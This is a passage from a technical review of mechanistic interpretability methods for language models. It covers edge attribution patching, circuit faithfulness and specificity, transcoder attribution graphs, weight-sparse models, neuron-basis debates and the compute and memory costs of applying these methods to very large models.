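A circuit found for one sentence pattern can even favor the wrong answers on another. The circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" was tested on "The teachers the parent". The full model gave the correct verb forms 12 percentage points more probability than the incorrect ones, but with this circuit the incorrect forms got 22 points more than the correct ones.

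Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the task can be phrased in an unlimited number of patterns. They tried models trained to have very few nonzero weights, hoping that a smaller circuit would have to handle every pattern, but those models also used different circuits for different patterns. The conclusion goes further than the evidence, since the comparisons cover only small models and a few tasks. Two circuits that share few edges may also carry out the same procedure through duplicate components. Still, an averaged circuit may describe no single prompt well, and a researcher should at least test it on patterns not used to discover it.

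Faithfulness also varies from prompt to prompt within one pattern, but this is less of a problem. On one subject-verb prompt, the faithfulness of a 31-edge circuit was 0.27 away from the perfect score of 1, while that of some larger circuits was about 80 away. Extreme values occur mostly when the full model scores the right and wrong answers almost equally, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend averaging across prompts before taking the ratio.

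### Is the circuit about this task at all?

A circuit can be stable because it contains parts that the model needs for every task. Li and Subramani checked for this in the five models on which they compared EAP-IG with RelP. For each of the six tasks, they defined the circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples. They did this once for heads and whole MLPs and once for individual MLP neurons.

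One study measured consistency as the share of a typical example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. It measured specificity as the accuracy lost on a task when that task's circuit was set to zero, minus the average loss from removing the other tasks' circuits.

| Units | Method | Consistency | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
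| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Removing the circuit that EAP-IG found for one task, such as science questions or Boolean logic, damaged performance on another, such as addition, about as much on average as removing the second task's own circuit. On most tasks, the circuits still passed the usual test of necessity, because removing them did more damage than removing a random set of parts of the same size. That test doesn't distinguish parts that perform addition from parts the model needs to produce any sensible text.

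In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, of which 14 were MLPs and three were attention heads. One of the heads attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, which is unrelated to any particular task. In the two Gemma models, more than 90% of the components in EAP-IG's circuits were MLPs.

Setting whole MLPs to zero is crude, but replacing them with average values led to the same conclusions. A stronger objection is that the study compared nodes. Two tasks could use the same MLPs through different connections, which Li and Subramani did not test. If so, edge circuits would be more specific than these figures suggest.

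### Paraphrases instead of corrupted prompts

Much of the instability comes from the corrupted prompts, which researchers have to design for each task. *Beyond Patching* proposes to find circuits without them. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, takes several paraphrases of each prompt and computes the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights. The paraphrases share the task but differ in wording, so whatever their gradients have in common should come from the task.

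The method has three steps:

1. Average the gradients over the paraphrases of each prompt.
2. In each layer, treat the attention heads as one block and the MLP as another. Use singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, to keep the directions that account for 95% of the gradients' squared size.
3. Score each head or MLP matrix by multiplying two numbers: how closely the block's gradients agree across prompts, and how much of the main directions lies in that component's own weights.

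For the first number, the program scales every gradient to length 1 and takes the length of their average. Two gradients that point the same way give 1, two at right angles give 0.71, and two opposite ones give 0.

On 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the rankings were comparable to or better than those of EAP and its variants. In GPT-2 small, the top ten heads for indirect object identification were all in the known circuit. Corrupted prompts are no longer needed to find the circuit, but checking it still requires them because the test replaced clean values with corrupted ones.

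Neither of the score's two numbers depends on how large a block's gradients are, so a block that barely affects the task could rank high if its small gradients all point the same way. The method is also hard to apply to large models because it compares a weight gradient for every prompt, and each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. For GPT-3, one gradient takes 350 gigabytes at two bytes per entry.

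### What checking costs

Testing one circuit on one prompt pair takes a run of the full model on each prompt and a run with everything outside the circuit corrupted. The first two runs serve every circuit, so the number of forward passes per pair is

2 + (circuit sizes) × (kinds of replacement) × (versions of the circuit)

Testing circuits of nine sizes, as in the competition that Arad and colleagues organised, takes 11 passes. If checking and discovery use the same number of prompts, checking takes more passes than EAP's 4 for three or more circuits, and more than EAP-IG's 16 for 15 or more.

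A circuit run also takes more computation than an ordinary forward pass, because every head and MLP receives its own mixture of clean and corrupted values. Computing these mixtures by multiplying full matrices adds as much work as EAP's dot products, which is equivalent to 0.2 forward passes for GPT-2 small and 9 for GPT-3. The table includes this extra work.

| Step | GPT-2 small | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
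| Discovery with EAP | 4 | 13 |
| Discovery with EAP-IG, five steps | 16 | 25 |
| Checking one circuit | 3 | 12 |
| Checking nine sizes | 13 | 92 |
| Nine sizes, three kinds of replacement | 34 | 272 |
| The same for 100 resampled circuits | 3,200 | 27,000 |

*All costs are in forward-pass equivalents per prompt pair.*

For GPT-3, checking nine circuit sizes takes several times as much computation as finding the circuit. With 1,000 pairs of 15 tokens, the check takes about 80 minutes at 10¹⁴ operations per second, and the computation in the last row takes 16 days. A program that skips the edges outside the circuit could start from a component's corrupted input and add only the changes that arrive along the circuit's edges, which would lower the total for nine sizes from 92 to about 19.

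Checking also takes a smaller share of the compute when it uses fewer prompts than discovery. The benchmark offers 10,000 training pairs for indirect object identification and 1,000 for each test. EAP-IG would need 160,000 forward-pass equivalents to run all the training pairs through GPT-2 small, while the test at nine circuit sizes would need about 13,000.

If a method scores each prompt pair separately, resampling doesn't require repeating the discovery. A researcher can save the scores, draw pairs at random and average their scores again. For GPT-3, the scores for 1,000 pairs fill about 500 gigabytes, and averaging them 100 times takes less arithmetic than three forward passes. The model has to be run again only to measure the faithfulness of each resampled circuit. ACDC and Edge Pruning must be rerun for each resample, because they make their decisions from all the prompts together.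 At several thousand GPU-hours per run, repeating Edge Pruning 100 times on GPT-3 would take hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours.

### Which checks work on the largest models

At hundreds of billions of parameters, a researcher can still measure faithfulness on new prompts, try a second kind of replacement, and test the circuit on sentence patterns that weren't used to find it. The number of runs these tests need doesn't grow with the model. Testing specificity also takes little compute. Removing each of six circuits on each of six tasks, with the 200 test prompts per task that Li and Subramani used, takes 7,200 forward passes. Checking consistency between examples takes no forward passes beyond those used for discovery, since it uses only saved scores.

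The largest models have no circuit found by hand to compare against, and no complete set of true patching effects. Researchers also can't test completeness on every subset of a circuit, which was already impossible for a circuit of 26 heads. InterpBench can expose a faulty method, but its models are too small to show that a method will work on a model with a hundred million edges. MIB gives better evidence because its models learned from ordinary text, but GPT-3 has about 80 times as many edges as MIB's largest model.

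A researcher can still compare the estimates with real patches on a sample of edges. Patching the 1,000 highest-scoring edges and 1,000 random ones on 100 prompt pairs would take 200,000 forward passes, or about three hours for GPT-3 on the same processor with 15-token prompts. Patching the high-scoring edges would show which scores are inflated, while the random sample would show whether large effects are common among the edges that the method ranked low. If only a handful of the 128 million edges were important, the random sample would almost certainly miss them.

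## What changes when the units are neurons or learned features?

A circuit can pass all these checks and still explain little, because heads and MLPs do many jobs at once. A researcher can know that an MLP matters for addition without knowing what it computes, since it contains thousands of neurons and may also belong to the circuits for unrelated tasks, as Li and Subramani found.

Li and Subramani's circuits of single neurons were much more specific to each task, but the neurons in them changed from prompt to prompt. Neurons are also considered hard to interpret because many seem polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers who accept this explanation train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder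 (SAE), to split the activations into a larger set of features, few of which are active at once.

### Possible edges and active edges

Splitting a model into 1,000 times as many units gives about a million times as many possible edges. Anthropic's largest set of features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that the company released in October 2024, has 30 million. But an inactive feature outputs zero, so it adds nothing to any later unit. On average, only 235 of the 30 million are active at a given token, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report in *Circuit Tracing*. For a prompt of 15 tokens, the difference is enormous:

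| Nodes counted | Number of nodes | Edges between them |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature at every token | 450 million | 5.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Active features only | 3,525 | 3.3 million |

Both edge counts include only edges that run from an earlier layer to a later one and never back to an earlier token, which leaves 8 of every 15 pairs. They don't account for the small share of pairs within the same layer.

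Finding the active features takes one multiplication by all the features' input vectors. For 30 million features in a model as wide as GPT-3, that is about as much computation as two forward passes. A circuit search can then skip the inactive features. It has no similar shortcut for heads and MLPs, because all of GPT-3's 128 million edges carry some signal on every prompt.

Long prompts bring the problem back. At 1,000 tokens, the same average gives 235,000 active features and about 14 billion edges.

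### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues used SAE features as the nodes of circuits for whole tasks. An SAE rewrites an activation *x* as

*x* = Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ + *b* + ε

where *f*ᵢ is the activation of feature *i*, *d*ᵢ is its direction, *b* is a constant and ε is whatever the SAE fails to capture. The attribution score of a feature is the change in *f*ᵢ between the two prompts, multiplied by the gradient of the metric with respect to *f*ᵢ. That gradient is the dot product of *d*ᵢ with the gradient at *x*, which the backward pass has already computed. Scoring every active feature therefore takes the usual three passes plus one dot product per feature, unless the researcher averages over several steps. Marks and colleagues also kept ε as a node, so the graph shows how much of the behaviour depends on something the SAE missed.

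People can tell what many of the nodes represent, so the circuits have practical uses. For example, the SHIFT procedure uses them to remove irrelevant features from a classifier. Marks and colleagues also built a pipeline that found thousands of feature circuits for behaviours it had discovered without human labels.

The edges are harder to interpret than the nodes. An SAE feature before an MLP affects a feature after it through thousands of neurons, whose response to the first feature depends on everything else in their input. Ameisen and colleagues consider SAEs a poor fit for circuits because they break down what the model represents at one point but not the computation that leads to the next representation.

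### A replacement for the MLPs

A transcoder is a network trained to imitate an MLP, predicting its output from its input by way of sparse features. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If *x*(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations and the predicted MLP output are

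*a*(ℓ) = JumpReLU(*E*(ℓ)*x*(ℓ))

*ŷ*(ℓ) = Σ *D*(*k*→ℓ)*a*(*k*), summed over layers *k* = 1, …, ℓ

JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between *ŷ* and the real MLP outputs, plus a penalty for having many active features. One feature can then replace a chain of near-duplicates in successive layers, which shortens paths. On one analogy prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder.

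To explain the model's next token on one prompt, the program builds an attribution graph:

1. Run the original model. Store the attention patterns and the factors by which normalisation rescales the residual stream, and hold both fixed.
2. Substitute the transcoder's prediction for each MLP output, and add an error term equal to whatever the prediction missed. On this prompt, the replacement now gives exactly the original output.
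3. For each active feature, run a backward pass from its input to everything before it, without passing through any MLP. Do the same from the output logits.
4. Multiply the result by each earlier feature's output vectors and activation to get the edges.

With attention and normalisation fixed, each feature's threshold is the only nonlinear step, so the input to a feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. These edges are exact, unlike EAP's scores, but they describe the replacement model rather than the original transformer.

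EAP needs only one backward pass because it measures every edge's effect on a single number, the metric. An attribution graph also records how the features affect one another, so each target needs its own backward pass. For the 15-token prompt, that means 3,525 backward passes, or at most about 7,000 forward-pass equivalents. Skipping both the MLPs and the weight gradients could reduce this to about 1,200 in a standard transformer, still far above the 25 that EAP-IG needs for GPT-3.

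At 1,000 tokens, there are 67 times as many backward passes, and each covers 67 times as many tokens, so the computation grows about 4,400-fold. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start from the output and compute only the edges into the most influential features.

### Pruning the graph

A graph with millions of edges is too large for a person to read, so the pruning step ranks nodes by their influence on the output along all paths. It takes the absolute values of the edges and scales those entering each node to add up to 1. Suppose the "Austin" logit gets 70% of its input from a feature that promotes saying "Austin" and 30% directly from a "Texas" feature, and the "Texas" feature also supplies half the input to the first feature. The "Texas" feature's influence is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.65.

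If *A* is the matrix of scaled edges, the influence over paths of every length is

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

By default, the program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group related features by hand into "supernodes" before drawing a diagram.

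### What the graphs showed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Haiku. They prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a path from "Dallas" features through "Texas" features to the answer, "Austin", as well as a more direct path. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This shows that an intermediate step about the state influences the model's answer.

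Another prompt asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Steering these features changed the last word of the second line, but only when the researchers steered at the line break. They found such planning features in about half the poems they examined.

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features estimate the size of the sum, while others compute its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so the last digit changed but the approximate size did not.

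These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanism.

### What the replacement leaves out

For Haiku, the largest transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Error terms represent the missing part in the graph, but they have no incoming edges and no interpretation, so a path traced back to one ends there. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph could not show what had led the model to refuse.

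Without error terms, the replacement matches the original much less closely. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer research model, using prompts that the model completed correctly but without great confidence. The best replacement chose the same next token as the original only half the time.

Freezing attention causes another failure. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model copied "B" from the list of options, but not how it had recognised 1945 as the right answer. In the circuit for indirect object identification, the S-Inhibition heads work by changing where later heads attend, so a graph with fixed attention would omit their role too. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of the attention patterns to the graphs. *Tracing Feature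 Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) goes further in GPT-2 and trains separate transcoders for queries and keys, for values and for MLPs.

Looking only at active features can also leave out part of the explanation. Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. To explain why the model invents an answer about someone unknown, a researcher has to know why those features stayed off, but the default graph omits them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, a method that needs the prompt pairs attribution graphs otherwise avoid.

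Researchers check a graph by changing features in the original model. With attention fixed, a direct edge is almost certain to pass this check because the edge and the experiment use the same weights, so effects that travel through several features are a better test. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. However, when the researchers made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the two responses diverged over successive layers.

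### The cost of training the replacement

Training the cross-layer transcoder, which has to happen before any graph can be built, takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes about 210 hours on one H100 GPU for Gemma 2 2B and about 3,844 hours for Gemma 2 9B.

These estimates fit a simple rule. In a model with *L* layers, each feature has one input vector and on average about *L*/2 output vectors, each as wide as the residual stream (*d*). Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, which gives

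operations ≈ 6 × tokens × features × *d* × (1 + *L*/2)

The rule reproduces both published figures to within about 3%. The table's parameter counts and entire GPT-3 row are estimates from this rule. The GPT-3 row assumes 30 million features and 16 billion training tokens, as in the largest run for Haiku.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Parameters in the replacement | Operations | H100 hours |
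|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 65 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 390 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |
| GPT-3 | 30 million | 16 billion | 18 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 960,000 |

The replacement is about 25 times the size of the model it explains for Gemma 2 2B, and about 100 times for GPT-3. Training one for GPT-3 would take more than five times as much computation as training GPT-3 did, and 2.6 times as much as patching every edge between heads and MLPs with 1,000 prompt pairs. But a trained replacement can be used for any number of prompts, while the patching sweep covers only one behaviour. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) could therefore offer graphs for popular open models to people who had not trained a replacement themselves.

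Most features are inactive at any given token, so software that skipped them could in principle reduce the computation by a factor of up to *L*/2, or 48 for GPT-3. Ameisen and colleagues had not built such software. A separate transcoder for each layer needs only one output vector per feature, but it needs many more features to perform as well as a cross-layer transcoder. With equal training compute, the cross-layer version performed as well or better.

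A perfect set of features would not make the model's weights readable either. Features have virtual weights between them, as heads do, and these should hold for every prompt. But millions of features share a residual stream only thousands of numbers wide, so nearly every pair has some weight between them by accident. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, use the term "interference weights" for those that are useless or harmful to the model. In the 18-layer model, a significant share of even the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together in the data. Attribution graphs avoid much of this problem by describing one prompt at a time, but they don't give a circuit for the whole task.

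### Training a model with few connections

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) makes circuits easier to find by changing how the model is trained. The OpenAI team trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and there are few possible edges to search.

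They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they trained a gate on every node to find the smallest circuit that still performed well, and replaced the activations of the nodes outside it with their averages. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same training loss.

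The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model fail. The model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for an explanation than a high faithfulness score on the prompts used to find it.

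This readability takes a lot of labour and compute. Gao and colleagues spent roughly a researcher-day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. The models are also very inefficient to train and run. The optimiser keeps gradients for all the weights, including the zeros, so if one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights has to train with 10 billion weights in total. Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones.

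Later work supports the claim that sparsity makes models easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, compared with almost none in ordinary models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits the number of active neurons instead. Given a description of a neuron, a language model predicted whether it would fire on a passage with 86.6% accuracy. This was 43% better than the result for an ordinary model with the same loss, which implies an accuracy of about 61% for the ordinary model, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

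None of this explains an existing model. To do that, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention layer and MLP. The sparse model then acts as a replacement, like a transcoder, and like a transcoder it may work differently from the original. Their results with bridges are preliminary.

### Reading the neurons directly

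Both approaches assume that an ordinary model's neurons are too tangled to study. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. In Cammarata's view, much of what looks like a jumble is a neuron that started with one function and took on related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

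A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a pole. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on the cutoff below which the audit ignores activations and on what counts as one job.

The companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tests the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel MLPs, called experts. The researchers ran three kinds of test:

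- **Sparsity.** For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.
- **Number of jobs.** They traced which earlier neurons made a neuron fire and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar cases. Most neurons had a single group, or one group that accounted for nearly all their effect.
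- **Description.** AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using only a description, a judge model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. When the judge predicted the strength of strong activations token by token, its predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

The 95% figure comes from an easy comparison, because a passage on chemistry is simple to tell from random text even if the description doesn't specify which chemistry passages make the neuron fire. Repairing the damage is a harder test, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that these matter most to the model, and they acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

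Cammarata also reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and refers readers to the companion paper for details. But the sparsity figures in that paper all come from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, as inneratom-ai (2026) noted in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The evidence for trillion-parameter models is therefore much weaker than the evidence at 35 billion parameters.

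*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises some of the sharp criticism the essay drew. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. All three commented on the essay before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements. Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), praises the work but points out that interpretability was meant to help anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A small rise in average loss on ordinary text is weak evidence about how a model will behave in such situations.

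Other studies of neurons give mixed results. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. But *DUNE* (2026) gives examples of neurons in Gemma 3 270M that no single description captures well. One responds to web-page styling and to conversational prose, and another to chemistry, biology and software. Gemma 3 270M is very small, so these examples are weak evidence about neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

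### More neurons per token in larger models

The cost of finding circuits depends more on the number of neurons that matter on a token than on their share of the model's neurons. inneratom-ai measured both in 23 open models by finding how many neurons each model had to keep on every token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
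| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number still rose about twentyfold. The number of pairs among them at a single token therefore rose about 420-fold, from 98 million to 41 billion.

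That is far more than the 235 features per token in Haiku's replacement. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the neurons keep the loss within 2.9% of the original, while the features leave a reconstruction error of 21.7% for the error terms to fill. Features give a smaller graph, but the researcher has to train the replacement first, and a remainder stays unexplained. Using neurons avoids both problems, but the researcher starts with a thousand times as many nodes.

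inneratom-ai also found that part of Goodfire's sparsity came from what it counted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. If the count includes the shared expert, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

### A description is not a circuit

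Describing a neuron labels one node, but doesn't show which nodes a behaviour depends on or how they interact. Tigges and colleagues trace connections, but only around one neuron at a time, to find out what that neuron does. They don't report a circuit for a task such as indirect object identification.

Even an accurate description of when a neuron fires can miss what it adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the output both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention John. They also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented related concepts, so a person could interpret them, but no single neuron held the fact.

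Good descriptions would still make circuits much more useful. Attribution patching already scores every neuron in about 4 forward-pass equivalents per prompt pair, and descriptions would let a researcher read the resulting list. GPT-3's 4.7 million neurons would need to be described only once. There is also evidence that the list can be short. inneratom-ai credits researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, with showing in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful, the finding stated in the title of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). Cammarata acknowledges that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

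Some uses of neurons don't require tracing how they work together in a circuit. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to steer the model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods.

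## What does it take to run these methods on a very large model?

A researcher has to load the whole model, store its activations and run a backward pass, whether the nodes are heads, neurons or features. On GPT-3, EAP takes only about as much arithmetic for each prompt pair as 13 forward passes, but it can need more memory than the model itself.

### Storing what every node writes

EAP compares each node's output on the clean prompt with its output on the corrupted one. GPT-3's 9,216 heads, 96 MLPs and embeddings make 9,313 nodes that write to the residual stream. Each writes 12,288 numbers per token, and a 16-bit number takes 2 bytes:

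9,313 × 12,288 × 2 bytes ≈ 229 MB per token

A 1,000-token prompt therefore needs 229 GB, almost three times what an 80 GB graphics processor (GPU) holds. The weights need another 350 GB.

Most of this space is avoidable. Each head first computes only 128 numbers, and a fixed matrix called the output projection then expands them to full width. If the program stores the 128 numbers instead, the 96 heads in a layer take up only as much space as one MLP:

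(96 × 2 + 1) × 12,288 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.7 MB per token

For 1,000 tokens that is 4.7 GB. Storing gradients at each head's queries, keys and values shrinks them in the same way, from 682 MB to about 9.5 MB per token. EAP computes its dot products one token at a time, so the program can expand the vectors for a few tokens, score the edges and discard the expanded copies. The expansion takes about a third as much compute as a forward pass.

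### Recomputation, batching and splitting

A backward pass also needs the values that each layer computed in the forward pass, which take up nearly 40 MB per token in GPT-3. The program can instead save only the residual stream at the start of each layer, about 2.4 MB per token, and rerun each layer when the backward pass reaches it. This recomputation adds the work of one forward pass.

Batching also limits memory. The program runs a few prompt pairs at a time, adds each edge's scores to a running total for that edge, and deletes everything else. For GPT-3's 128 million edges, these totals fill about 0.5 GB, however many prompts the researcher uses.

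The model's weights still have to fit in memory. Engineers can split them across GPUs by giving each GPU some of the layers (pipeline parallelism) or a slice of every layer (tensor parallelism). *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) used tensor parallelism to run 70-billion-parameter models on two 80 GB GPUs, but only to generate text. Each model's weights take about 140 GB, which leaves little room for gradients. A 530-billion-parameter model needs about 1 TB of memory and several connected machines, according to *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024).

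Tensor parallelism also puts heads from the same layer on different GPUs. To score an edge whose endpoints are on different GPUs, the program has to send one of the two vectors to the other GPU, which is another reason to keep the vectors in compact form.

### Compressed weights

Developers often release large models with 4-bit or 8-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes one such model, a mixture of experts with 284 billion parameters. The model uses 4-bit weights for the experts and 8-bit weights elsewhere.

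EAP can still compute gradients when the model's weights are compressed. It needs gradients only for internal values, so the program can decompress a weight matrix, multiply by it and discard the copy. The difficulty is that code written for fast text generation often has no backward pass, and some of it also rounds the internal values. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradients computed through it would vanish. Programmers usually avoid this by ignoring the rounding in the backward pass.

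Converting the weights to 16 bits avoids these problems, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash would then need 568 GB instead of somewhere between 142 and 284 GB.

Low precision can also hide the effects a researcher wants to measure. In *PAHQ*'s tests on GPT-2 small, ACDC performed little better than chance with 8-bit arithmetic. A model trained for low precision may be less affected, but the effect of one edge among 100 million will still often be smaller than the rounding error.

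### Fast attention code

Modern software computes attention in small blocks and never stores the full pattern of which token attends to which. For GPT-3, storing these patterns would take 18 GB for 1,000 tokens and 184 TB for 100,000 tokens.

Plain EAP needs gradients at the queries, keys and values, which fast attention code for training already supplies. It doesn't need attention weights, but information flow routes and the softmax fix in AtP* do. A program for these two methods has to recompute the weights one layer at a time, or in smaller pieces for long prompts.

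### Shared keys and values

The edge formula gives every head its own queries, keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. *Weight Patching* (2026) therefore had to treat Llama-2-13B, in which each head has its own keys and values, differently from Llama-3.1-8B, in which heads share them.

Changing a shared key affects every head in its group, so counting a separate key edge for each head overstates the number of connections. Llama-3.1-405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, has 126 layers of 128 heads, with eight sets of keys and values per layer. Counting each shared key and value once gives 128 + 8 + 8 = 144 attention inputs per layer instead of 384, and reduces the edge count from 391 million to 147 million.

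A coarser graph reduces the computation needed to score edges much further. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) counts 2,041 edges in GPT-2 small and 43,993 in Qwen3-4B. These totals match a graph in which each head writes separately but all the heads in a layer share one input. With edges defined this way, GPT-3 would have about 900,000, and scoring them would take less than a tenth of the compute of one forward pass, instead of the compute of nine. The circuit would show which heads supply information to a layer, but not which heads in that layer use it.

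Splitting a layer's output among its heads also takes care. Gemma 3 normalises the sum of its heads' outputs before adding it to the residual stream. *Circuit Condensation* therefore computes the scaling factor from the full sum, applies it to each head's share, and checks that the shares reproduce the unmodified model.

### When a patch changes which expert runs

The router in a mixture-of-experts model picks the highest-scoring experts for each token. Suppose it picks only one, and expert A scores 2.0 while expert B scores 1.9. Running A adds 5 to the metric, and running B adds 1. If patching an earlier head lowers A's score by 0.2, B runs instead and the metric falls by 4. The gradient through the router is zero, because a tiny change in the scores would not change which expert runs.

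Averaging gradients along a path doesn't solve this, because the slope is zero on either side of the switch and the whole effect lies in the jump between them. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) measured the gap between the sum of integrated-gradients scores and the actual change in output on 60 questions. In a mixture-of-experts model, the gap stayed large and unstable as the number of steps grew.

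Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, tested the problem directly on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B. Both models run eight experts per layer for each token. The researchers replaced an active expert with an inactive one in up to three layers, at the last token of a multiple-choice question. They then predicted the change in the gap between the reference answer's logit and a competitor's. Even five-step second-order correction, which had nearly eliminated the error on some tasks in ordinary models, made large errors here. To find out why, they ran the models again with the later layers' choice of experts fixed:

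| | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, later experts free to change | 0.0553 | 0.1215 |
| Average error, later experts fixed | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |
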